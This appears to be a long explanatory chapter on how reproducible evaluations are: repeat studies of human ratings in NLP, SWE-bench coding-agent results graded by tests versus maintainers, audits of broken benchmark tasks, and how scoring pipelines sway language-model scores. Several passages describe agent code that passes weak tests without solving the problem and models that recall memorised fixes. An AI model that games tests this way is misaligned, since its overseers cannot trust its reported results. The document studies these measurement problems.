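$$CV^* = 100 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{4n}\right) \frac{s^*}{|m|}$$

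Here $n$ is the number of scores, $m$ is their mean, and $s^*$ is their standard deviation with a correction for small samples. The factor in brackets is a further correction, because a coefficient of variation calculated from two or three scores tends to be too low.

In one of the six experiments, raters judged the readability of questions and answers that a program had generated about children's stories. On a scale from 1 to 5, the program averaged 4.71 in the original and 3.85 in the repeat. The calculation requires a scale that starts at 0, so the scores become 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28. Their ordinary standard deviation is 0.608, and for two scores the correction means dividing by 0.798, which gives 0.762. Therefore

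$$CV^* = 100 \times 1.125 \times \frac{0.762}{3.28} \approx 26.1$$

With two scores, the result is almost exactly their difference as a percentage of their mean (0.86 is 26% of 3.28). Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good, values between about 10 and 30 medium, and higher values poor.

This score of 26 looks mediocre because the new raters were stricter. They gave all three sources of questions lower marks but ranked them in the same order. The program's lead over a simpler system was 0.63 points in the original and 0.71 in the repeat. A bias that lowers all scores equally mostly cancels when researchers compare systems, so the 2025 round also reports correlations and the share of system pairs that kept their order.

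### How closely the repeats matched

The table gives the average CV* across systems for each experiment. When two laboratories repeated an experiment, CV* covers the original study and both repeats, and the last column gives each repeat separately.

| What raters judged | How they answered | Raters per study | Average CV* | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How informative summaries were | Picked the best and worst of four | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
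| Which paraphrase kept the meaning better | Picked one of two | 120 in each repeat, unknown in the original | 4.1 | 6 of 6; 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions and answers | 1 to 5 | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept the meaning | 0 to 100 | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | Ranked two | 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1; 0 of 1 |
| Whether scientific definitions contained errors | Yes or no | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

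Five of the eight repeats ranked all their systems in the same order as the original evaluations. One of those five compared only two systems, so its ranking would have matched the original half the time by chance. Another repeat ranked the same two systems in the reverse order, but their average ranks were nearly equal, at 1.49 and 1.46.

The difference between the original and repeated results is harder to dismiss in the experiment on rewritten sentences, where the system with the highest original score, 90 out of 100, came last in the repeat with 46. The original paper showed its scores only in a bar chart, so the second laboratory had to estimate them by counting pixels, but this introduced an error of at most 0.3 points.

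The definitions show why agreement among raters does not guarantee a repeatable result. Two people judged each definition and could use the internet to check it. They disagreed on 19% to 22% of each system's definitions in the original evaluation, and on 21% to 27% in the repeat. Yet the share of one system's definitions that both raters thought wrong rose from 16% to 57%. The two pairs of raters were about equally consistent, but they seem to have had different ideas of what counts as an error. Language models given the same task ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters.

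The researchers also scored the definitions by a second rule, counting an error if at least one rater reported it. By this rule, each of the three systems had errors in 78% of its definitions in the repeat, so the repeat no longer distinguished them. The average CV* nevertheless improved from 58.7 to 39.5.

CV* also depends on whether researchers count errors or their absence. For the system whose share of definitions with errors went from 16% to 57%, CV* is 112. If researchers had counted definitions without errors, the same judgments would have given 84% and 43%, and a CV* of 64. The bands for good, medium and poor results therefore mean different things on different scales.

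The two experiments with the best values benefited from asking raters to pick a best and a worst text. Scores from this design always add up to zero, so a new panel cannot give every system a lower score. But both experiments also reproduced the full ranking, which the design did not guarantee.

Belz and colleagues list 26 sets of results from the rounds of 2023 to 2025. With exact CV* limits of 10 and 30, 8 are good, 13 medium and 5 poor. Results tended to be closer when raters compared texts with one another (average CV* of 16) than when they scored them separately (23). Results also tended to be closer in experiments with many raters and few possible answers, although one evaluation of summaries had good results on all three criteria with three raters. In another experiment, more than 130 raters per study counted facts in generated texts. CV* was 12 for facts that the data supported and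 85 for facts that the data contradicted. Part of this gap may arise because contradictions are rarer and CV* grows as the average approaches zero.

These patterns could help in designing an evaluation, but they don't show what makes results repeat closely. Features such as side-by-side comparison and large panels often occur together, and ReproHum had to give up the balanced design that might have separated their effects. The 26 sets also come disproportionately from authors who had kept their files and replied to emails, and evaluations by less careful authors may well repeat less closely.

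### The Human Evaluation Datasheet

ReproHum's laboratories recorded each experiment on a standard form, the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS). *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022) describes the second version, which has 29 questions about the experiment and another 17 for each criterion. A team that had people rate fluency, accuracy and overall quality would therefore answer 80 questions.

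The current version, *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025), has separate questions on whether the raters were experts in the subject, were paid, knew the researchers or were the researchers themselves. Users also record how they chose the texts and checked the quality of the answers, and what raters saw on the screen. For each criterion, they copy the name and definition exactly as raters saw them, and give the scale and any measure of agreement.

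Users also classify each criterion, which helps when its name is misleading. They state whether it concerns the form of a text, its content or both, and whether raters judged the text by itself, against the system's input or against outside knowledge. Two teams evaluating the "accuracy" of summaries would classify the criterion differently if one checked them against the original article and the other against the facts. This classification still takes judgment. The 2025 ReproNLP overview calls the criterion for the rewritten sentences "Semantic Similarity" in one table and "Meaning Preservation" in others, and classifies it as form in one place and content in another.

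Users of the first version told its designers that it was mostly straightforward but took considerable effort. They had trouble with the questions about criteria and about statistical power, the chance that a sample of a given size will reveal a real difference. Shimorina and Belz acknowledge that researchers have little incentive to do the work, since it mainly benefits later researchers and a paper can appear without it. They planned a shorter version that would halve the effort. For the 2025 version, Belz and Thomson instead added two questions and split seven others into parts, but users now fill it in with an online tool that checks for gaps and produces an appendix for the paper. Belz and Thomson say the effort falls substantially with each use.

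A completed form can still mislead readers. During ReproHum, authors sometimes believed they had supplied a detail when their description was too general to follow. Belz and colleagues suggest asking an outsider to fill in the form from the paper and seeing where that person gets stuck, although this adds even more work. An outsider might also catch inconsistencies. For example, Mei and colleagues recommend a short paragraph as a minimum report and offer one about their own study as a model. Their model paragraph gives 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions, but their methods section gives 81%.

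### Disagreement as a result

Researchers often treat disagreement between raters as noise to reduce. About 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed describe how the researchers resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote or averaging. Some researchers kept only the texts on which all raters agreed. But people can read the same text carefully and still judge it differently. In a 2024 paper, Eve Fleisig and colleagues call for researchers to report such disagreements in more detail. They also point out that a single figure for agreement mixes real differences of opinion with the effects of unclear instructions.

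An average can hide the difference between a dull text and a divisive one. A story that four raters all give 3 out of 5 has the same average as a story that two raters give 1 and two give 5, but a publisher would want to know which had happened.

Real differences of opinion also limit how closely a repeated evaluation can match the original. Suppose 60% of readers prefer text A to text B and the rest prefer B. A majority of three randomly chosen readers will favour B about 35% of the time, so two such panels will reach opposite verdicts about 46% of the time, even if every rater answers carefully. More raters would make the verdict more stable, but 40% of readers would still prefer B.

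This argument is stronger for some criteria than for others. Whether a joke is funny depends on the reader, but a rater who misses a wrong date in a summary has made a mistake. The definitions experiment falls between these cases, because people may agree on the facts and still differ over whether a simplification counts as an error.

Researchers can partly separate differences of opinion from carelessness by having the same people rate some texts twice. The 2025 datasheet has new questions for recording how well each rater's two answers agree. A rater who changes their answer was probably guessing or inattentive. A rater who repeats an unusual answer more likely holds that view or misread the instructions the same way both times, and a follow-up question could show which.

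Other researchers can examine such differences only if the original team publishes every rater's answer to every text, labeled with a code for each rater. The raters' backgrounds also matter, since people of different ages or first languages may judge the same text differently. However, 29% of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed give no information about who the raters were.

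## Coding agents: automated tests and maintainers' judgement

Companies that build coding agents, AI systems that edit and run code by themselves, usually report how often the agents' work passes automated tests. They do this because anyone can run code and see whether it works, which seems to make it easier to judge than a summary. But a software project's maintainers also have to read, extend and repair its code for years. When four maintainers reviewed changes that had passed the tests, they rejected more than half.

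### How SWE-bench Verified grades a change

Those changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method). Its tasks are based on the history of 12 open-source Python projects. In such projects, a user reports a bug or requests a feature in a short text called an issue, and a developer responds with a proposed code change, called a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then asks for revisions or merges the change, making it part of the project.

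OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark grades coding agents. The agent receives the text of an issue and the code from before the issue was fixed, and writes its own fix. It never sees the tests, most of which come from the pull request that originally fixed the issue. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass both before and after the original fix, and check that the agent has not broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

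Some tests in the original SWE-bench failed correct solutions, so OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. "Verified" refers to this screening of the tasks, and the agents' changes are checked only by running the tests.

### Maintainers review the same changes

In March 2026 Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which maintainers reassessed agents' changes. Two of the four maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

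METR took the agents' changes from Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a public collection of benchmark results, rather than running the agents itself. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR's counts by model total 265 changes that had passed the tests, and the remaining 31 match the number of failed changes it used for a separate check.

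The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each change or requested revisions. They knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. They could not use the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore any lack of new tests. This favoured the agents, because maintainers normally expect contributors to write some.

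To find out how strict these maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged long before. The maintainers accepted only 68%. Their objections seem to have been mostly minor, since they rated the average human-written change as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

If reviewers reject about a third of the changes that their own projects once merged, some of their objections to the agents' work probably reflect strictness or personal taste too. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human-written changes:

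$$\text{adjusted acceptance} = \frac{\text{acceptance of the model's changes}}{0.68}$$

If the maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of the tasks, the model's adjusted score is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human-written changes pass the tests.

Averaged over the five models, acceptance by maintainers was 34.9 percentage points below the test score without the adjustment and 24.2 points below it with the adjustment. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If $T$ is the average test score and $M$ the average unadjusted acceptance, then

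$$T - M = 34.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad T - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2$$

which gives $M \approx 22.7$ and $T \approx 57.6$. For every 100 tasks, the agents passed the tests on about 58. The maintainers accepted the changes for about 23, or 33 after the adjustment. METR sums this up by saying that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass.

The adjustment relies on only 47 human-written changes, so their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. That range would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's error margins leave out this uncertainty, but the gap remains large at either end.

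Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that the reviewers were as likely to reject a good change by an agent as a good change by a person. This may be false, because the human-written changes had already gone through a round of review and revision, and a maintainer might have remembered some of them or recognised an AI model's style. METR therefore warns against reading the result as a comparison of AI with human programmers.

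The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so these figures cannot distinguish a demanding project from a demanding reviewer.

### Why maintainers rejected working code

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could catch the first two kinds of failure, but the benchmark does not try to measure code quality.

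Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes show differences between models that can't be seen in the test scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without solving the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many tasks that had previously failed the tests failed only on code quality, so the model had improved even though maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

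METR also asked whether maintainers thought each change was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written changes met this standard. The adjusted scores were again roughly half the test scores, so a few trivial complaints cannot explain the gap.

### Has the gap been growing?

Test scores also rose 9.6 points a year faster from model to model than maintainers' acceptance rates did, though this estimate changes a good deal with the choice of data. If the difference is real, forecasts based on the benchmark would exaggerate both how useful agents are and how fast they are improving.

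| Data used | How much faster test scores rose, points per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that were the best when released | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The main estimate is less than two standard errors from zero. Leaving out GPT-5, the only model that was not the best at its release, cuts the estimate by more than half, and in scikit-learn the maintainers' acceptance rose faster. The standard errors also leave out the uncertainty from having so few models, and a trend line through five points can shift a lot when one changes. METR calls the result only weak evidence.

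METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgements. The two horizons again clearly differ in length, but the estimate of how much their growth rates differ is too imprecise to use.

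### An earlier study with stricter criteria

METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and smaller study published in August 2025, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Its changes passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff examined 15 of the changes by hand and found that none could be merged as it stood.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not properly do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers typically needed for the whole task.

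The two studies used different criteria. In 2025 a change could fail for missing tests, which the 2026 maintainers were told to ignore. The earlier tasks were also much larger, with human-written solutions that changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. Four changes is also a very small sample. If maintainers accepted about 40% of passing changes, the later study's unadjusted rate, they would reject all four about 13% of the time by chance.

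### One attempt, and models from 2025

Each agent in the 2026 study had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the problems. The newest model tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025. Epoch AI has since upgraded the software the models use to read files and run commands, and scores rose significantly, so even the same models might now produce different code changes.

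Nobody seems to have repeated METR's review with models from 2026. The closest later work is a benchmark by Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote its 150 tasks and turned their own standards for merging into a list of criteria (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are blockers, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. The rest add to the score according to their weight.

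One task asks for a new function that prints warnings, to be used for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly, which the maintainer had made a blocker. The output was the same, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, the message would be split.

In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1, according to LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results. Part of the rise may come from revisions to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0. The scores suggest that newer models meet maintainers' standards more often. They do not show whether the gap METR found has narrowed, because that would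 require scoring the same changes both by tests alone and by a maintainer. Outsiders cannot do this because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them.

Records from real projects look more favourable to agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) counts 33,596 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, of which maintainers merged 71%. People choose what to give an agent, can discard poor results before anyone else sees them, and can ask for revisions, so these pull requests are not single attempts at assigned tasks. In the November 2026 blog post *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza recalls that AI-written fixes used to be wrong or superficial but over the past year began "pretty much landing in the right ballpark".

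A maintainer's decision to merge is also an imperfect criterion. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people. Maintainers had missed those problems in review, much as a test suite can.

### OpenAI audits the tests

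While METR studied changes that passed the tests, OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's February 2026 article describing the grading, at least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, but the true share of flawed tasks could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

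The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that requires a detail not given in the issue. In one task from the pylint project, for example, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the original developer happened to create. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails every test in the file. The score then depends on guessing a name, as it did with the bowling programs in the TDD experiment.

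In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests cover work that the description leaves out. For example, one pull request in the sympy project fixed three bugs in the same function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

OpenAI also found that every model it examined could reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions from memory. Remembering the original fix is especially useful when the tests require a detail that the task description omits, so a capable model may fail such a test while one that has seen the answer passes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

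OpenAI withdrew that recommendation five months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways.

| | AI agents, with a researcher's final decision | Software engineers, five per task |
|---|---|---|
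| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share where weak tests were the main problem | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The 30% figure is a rounded compromise between the two reviews, which differ by 49 tasks even though both started from the same 286. The engineers were more likely to call a task broken and to find several faults in it. Neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter did not select, so both may have missed some flaws.

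A model can still pass a broken task. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones could score at most 70%, so the best model must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10% of the total. It could have guessed what the tests required, remembered the original fix, or made mistakes that the tests were too weak to detect.

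### Weak tests pass bad work

A false pass occurs when unacceptable work passes the tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a tool for building websites. The task is to change how Django hands a password to a database program. The password has to be text, and the original fix converts it if necessary. The benchmark's test uses only the password "secret", which is already text, so changes from 25 agents passed even though they left out the conversion. Those changes would fail if someone had set a number as the password.

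Yu and colleagues used a language model to write incorrect fixes that would pass the existing tests, and then new tests that would catch those fixes. They ran the new tests on 11,041 changes that had passed the original tests, all written by the 30 leading agents. They also ran the extra tests from an earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), on the same changes.

| Extra tests | Passing changes that now fail | Average fall in score, points |
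|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 105 (1%) | 0.7 |
| SWE-ABS, without 53 tasks whose new tests were too strict | 1,683 (15%) | 11.2 |
| SWE-ABS, with those tests corrected | 2,184 (20%) | 14.6 |

With the corrected SWE-ABS tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), by a third group, had estimated that three agents' scores would fall by an average of 4.5 points. The estimates vary so much partly because each group could find only the kinds of mistakes it looked for.

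The 53 tasks in the table show the risk of making tests more demanding, because their new tests required some peculiarity of the original fix and could have failed a correct alternative. Yu and colleagues found these tasks by inspecting all 500 by hand. Even the new test in the password example could be called too strict, because the issue, as they summarise it, does not mention passwords that are numbers. Testers disagreed about invalid inputs in the bowling task for the same reason.

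### Strict tests fail good work

A false failure occurs when acceptable work fails the tests. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for tests that could cause one. They gave two language models each task's description and tests and asked whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail. Both models' answer was yes for 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro.

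In one flagged Django task, a form crashes when someone enters an extremely large year. The test requires the repaired form to return the text "0-0-0", although the issue doesn't specify a return value. A fix that returned what the user had typed, as the form already did with other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 changes that had failed the original tests. Of these, 61% passed. Because loosening any test lets more changes pass, they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% passed those. If all the newly passing changes on flagged tasks were correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit, because a change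 can pass the looser test and still be wrong.

These figures seem to contradict METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption by showing maintainers 31 failed changes, which covered 27 issues. The tests had wrongly failed a valid change for only one of those issues. But METR did not pick the changes at random, and with one case in 27 the true rate could be as high as 19%. The two studies also define a false failure differently. If a change solves the problem in clumsy code but fails the tests, Aggarwal and Hu count it as a false failure, while METR does not if the maintainer would also have rejected it.

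### What a pass rate leaves open

Call the share of tasks on which a model's work is acceptable $q$. Let $\alpha$ be the false-pass rate, the share of unacceptable work that passes, and $\beta$ the false-failure rate, the share of acceptable work that fails. The observed pass rate $p$ is then

$$p = q(1 - \beta) + (1 - q)\alpha$$

The first term counts good work that passes and the second counts bad work that passes. If both error rates were the same for every model, the benchmark would normally still rank the models correctly, but the differences between them would be multiplied by $1 - \alpha - \beta$. For example, with a false-pass rate of 20% and a false-failure rate of 10%, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 7.

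But error rates can differ between models, as METR's finding about GPT-5's code quality suggests. In the following invented example, two models each attempt 100 tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable changes | 50 | 70 |
| Acceptable changes that fail | 5 (β = 10%) | 14 (β = 20%) |
| Unacceptable changes that pass | 15 of 50 (α = 30%) | 4 of 30 (α = 13%) |
| Changes that pass | 45 + 15 = 60 | 56 + 4 = 60 |

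Both models score 60%, but Model B does acceptable work on 20 more tasks. Model A might write code that handles only the cases the tests check, while Model B might often choose function names that differ from those in the tests. This is condition-dependent error, where the conditions are models rather than treatments.

Published error figures are easy to misread because their denominators differ. Yu and colleagues report that 20% of passing changes were wrong, whereas $\alpha$ is the share of wrong changes that passed. Of every 100 attempts in their data, about 74 passed, and 15 of those were wrong. If no correct changes failed, the other 26 attempts were also wrong, so 15 of 41 wrong changes passed, which is more than a third.

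A benchmark's users can estimate $q$ without knowing either error rate if reviewers examine a random sample of each model's passing changes and another of its failing ones. For Model A, they would find that about 75% of the passing changes and 12.5% of the failing ones were acceptable:

$$q = 0.60 \times 0.75 + 0.40 \times 0.125 = 0.50$$

For Model B, the same calculation with 93% and 35% gives 0.70. METR's maintainers provided a figure for each model's passing changes, but they saw only 31 failing changes, too few to give a separate figure for each model. Getting those figures would take more of the maintainers' time but no new agent runs, as long as whoever ran the benchmark had kept the failed changes.

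## Language-model benchmarks: the same answers scored in different ways

Most language-model benchmarks consist of questions, usually with stored answers, rather than tests that can be run. A scoring program has to find the model's answer in its output and decide whether that answer is right. The score therefore also depends on how people word the prompt, run the model and read the output. Researchers have varied each of these steps while holding the others fixed.

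### From a question to a percentage

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "How much does Mia pay for three tickets at 6 dollars each?", and the stored answer is 18. Whoever runs the benchmark puts the question into a prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples and instructions on how to format the answer. The model writes a reply under settings that limit the reply's length and control how random the model's word choices are. A scoring program then extracts an answer from the reply, compares it with 18, and averages the results over all the questions.

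Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write these steps as a chain of functions:

$$\text{score} = A(E(I(m, P(D))))$$

From the inside out, $D$ is the set of questions, $P$ turns them into prompts, $I$ runs the model $m$, $E$ extracts and scores the answers, and $A$ averages the results. The researchers audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 10 models, using two kinds of test. In re-scoring, they applied a new rule to stored outputs. This re-measures the same raw data, so any change in the score comes from the rule. In re-generation, they changed an earlier step and had the model answer again. The score may then change because the model does better or worse, because its replies take a form the scoring program handles differently, or by chance.

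| Step | Typical choices | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Wording, layout, worked examples and their order | New outputs |
| Running the model | Length limit, randomness, software | New outputs |
| Extraction | Last number, number after a marker | Same outputs, new scores |
| Matching or judging | Exact match, partial match, a judge model | Same outputs, new scores |
| Averaging | Whether unreadable answers count | Same outputs, new scores |

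### Prompts and worked examples

A prompt's appearance can change without changing its meaning, for example through extra blank lines or a request for a different output format. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested five families of output format on four models and seven tasks, and found that some models were far more sensitive to format than others. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites differences of up to 76 percentage points for an older model, LLaMA-2-13B (2023), after subtle formatting changes.

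Such changes can also alter how models rank, because they affect some models more than others. *Brittlebench* (2026) added typos, extra punctuation and similar changes to the prompts given to six open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A single change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases, although some of these may have been swaps between nearly equal models.

The order of worked examples can also change a model's score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects, using the same five examples in five different orders. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, and the examples' original order gave the lowest score. The experiment tested only one model, so it cannot show whether the order would change how models rank.

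These experiments all produced new outputs, so part of the effect may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that scoring causes most of it. When a judge model replaced rigid matching rules, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across prompts fell from 28 points to half a point. On NarrativeQA, a test of reading comprehension, the correlation between model rankings under different prompts rose from 0.40 to 0.87. Carefully written matching rules gave similar stability. A new prompt may therefore leave a model's knowledge intact but change the form of its answers so that they no longer match a rigid rule.

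### Length limits and randomness

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the person running it limits how many it can write in a reply. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems much like the one about Mia's tickets. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored 51.55%, and 59.2% of its replies reached the limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%, and almost every reply finished.

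Berriche and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on one benchmark even though every request had failed. The benchmark allowed five tokens per answer, but the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. The scoring program found matching letters in the error messages and counted them as correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At temperature 0, or greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token, and higher settings let it pick others more often. Temperature usually makes little difference to scores. *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, reports changes of at most 0.8 points on its knowledge and reasoning questions. *GYROval* (2026), which measures cultural values, found no significant difference for any of 11 models, and their ranking hardly changed.

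Temperature matters more for a model that is close to failing. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a model its developers had compressed so heavily that it often repeated itself endlessly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 broke some of these loops and increased accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. In the cybersecurity audit, one benchmark's paper specified a temperature of 1.0, but its published script used greedy decoding. The choice between the two changed the score of Primus-Merged, a small specialised model, by 40 points, mostly by affecting whether the model kept to the required format.

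### The software that runs the model

Even with greedy decoding, a model can give different answers on different software. Programs for running models add and round numbers in different ways, which slightly changes the probability of each token. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can make the model pick the other one, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on a reference program and five popular alternatives, with the same prompts, precision and hardware. One small reasoning model scored 78.47% on GSM8K with the reference program and 61.87% with Ollama. Another model's scores on the same test stayed within 0.4 points.

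In 19 of 20 combinations of program and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as with the reference program. In the exception, two models scored 35.86% and 33.33% with the reference program but 35.35% and 35.86% with another. The test has 198 questions, so the first model went from five questions ahead of the second to one behind. The other models' scores were mostly too far apart for a change of program to alter their order.

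Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran three models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each, on five programs. Under greedy decoding, switching from the reference program to Ollama changed a Llama model's scores by 5.5 points on average, but a Gemma model's by only 1.0. Differences in arithmetic do not explain all of the variation between programs, since Ollama uses a converted copy of the model and another program handles prompts differently.

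The researchers estimate that the software accounts for about 39% of the variance that users see with default settings. The rest comes from random sampling and from the defaults, which differ widely. By default, one program stops after 16 tokens, while Ollama has no limit. Users can remove much of the remaining variation by setting the same options in every program. The 39% is approximate because the software and the settings can interact, and larger models may behave differently.

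### Finding and matching the answer

Verma also isolated the extraction rule by storing one set of 1,319 GSM8K replies and scoring it in three ways.

| Extraction rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after a required marker | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after a phrase such as "answer is" or an equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

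The second rule missed answers that did not follow the marker, while the third often picked up a number from the middle of the working. The last-number rule did best here, but it would take 3 instead of 18 as the answer if a model wrote "She pays 18 dollars for the 3 tickets". The name of a rule is also not enough to identify it. Elsewhere Verma reports a "strict" accuracy of 92.04% for the same model, problems and token limit, compared with 87.87% for the marker rule, so something else must have differed.

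After extracting an answer, the program checks whether it matches the stored one. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied what models lose when researchers train them further. On one task, a trained model wrote "1" where the stored answer was "Item 1". The model scored 55.0% under strict matching and 98.1% under a rule that treated the two forms as equal, so strict matching would have made a change of format look like a large loss of ability. The researchers wrote the looser rule after seeing such outputs but finalized it before their main experiment.

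The matching rule made a much bigger difference on one benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, which reports several scores without saying which is the official one. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact match, in which the whole reply must equal the stored answer, and the same outputs scored 80.0% under prefix match, in which the reply only has to begin with it. If the answer is B, for example, "B, because..." fails exact match but passes prefix match. Prefix match can also make mistakes, since a reply that begins "A common error is..." might count as choosing A.

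Such gaps are unusual. Among the eight models affected by the extraction rule, the median difference was only 1.3 points. But a rule that barely affects most models and badly distorts the score of one produces condition-dependent error, which can change a ranking. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), however, a better way of extracting amounts from stored replies narrowed the gap between two models from 14 accepted cases to four without changing their order.

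Multiple-choice benchmarks can avoid extracting answers from text by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D. In 2023, three widely used implementations of MMLU gave the same model different scores, partly because they compared different probabilities. The choice between probabilities and written answers can still reverse the ranking of two models. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Qwen3.6 led Gemma-4 85.9% to 45.7% when the models wrote their answers, but Gemma-4 led 86.6% to 59.2% when the program compared probabilities. Berriche and colleagues do not consider either method better in general.

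### A model as the judge

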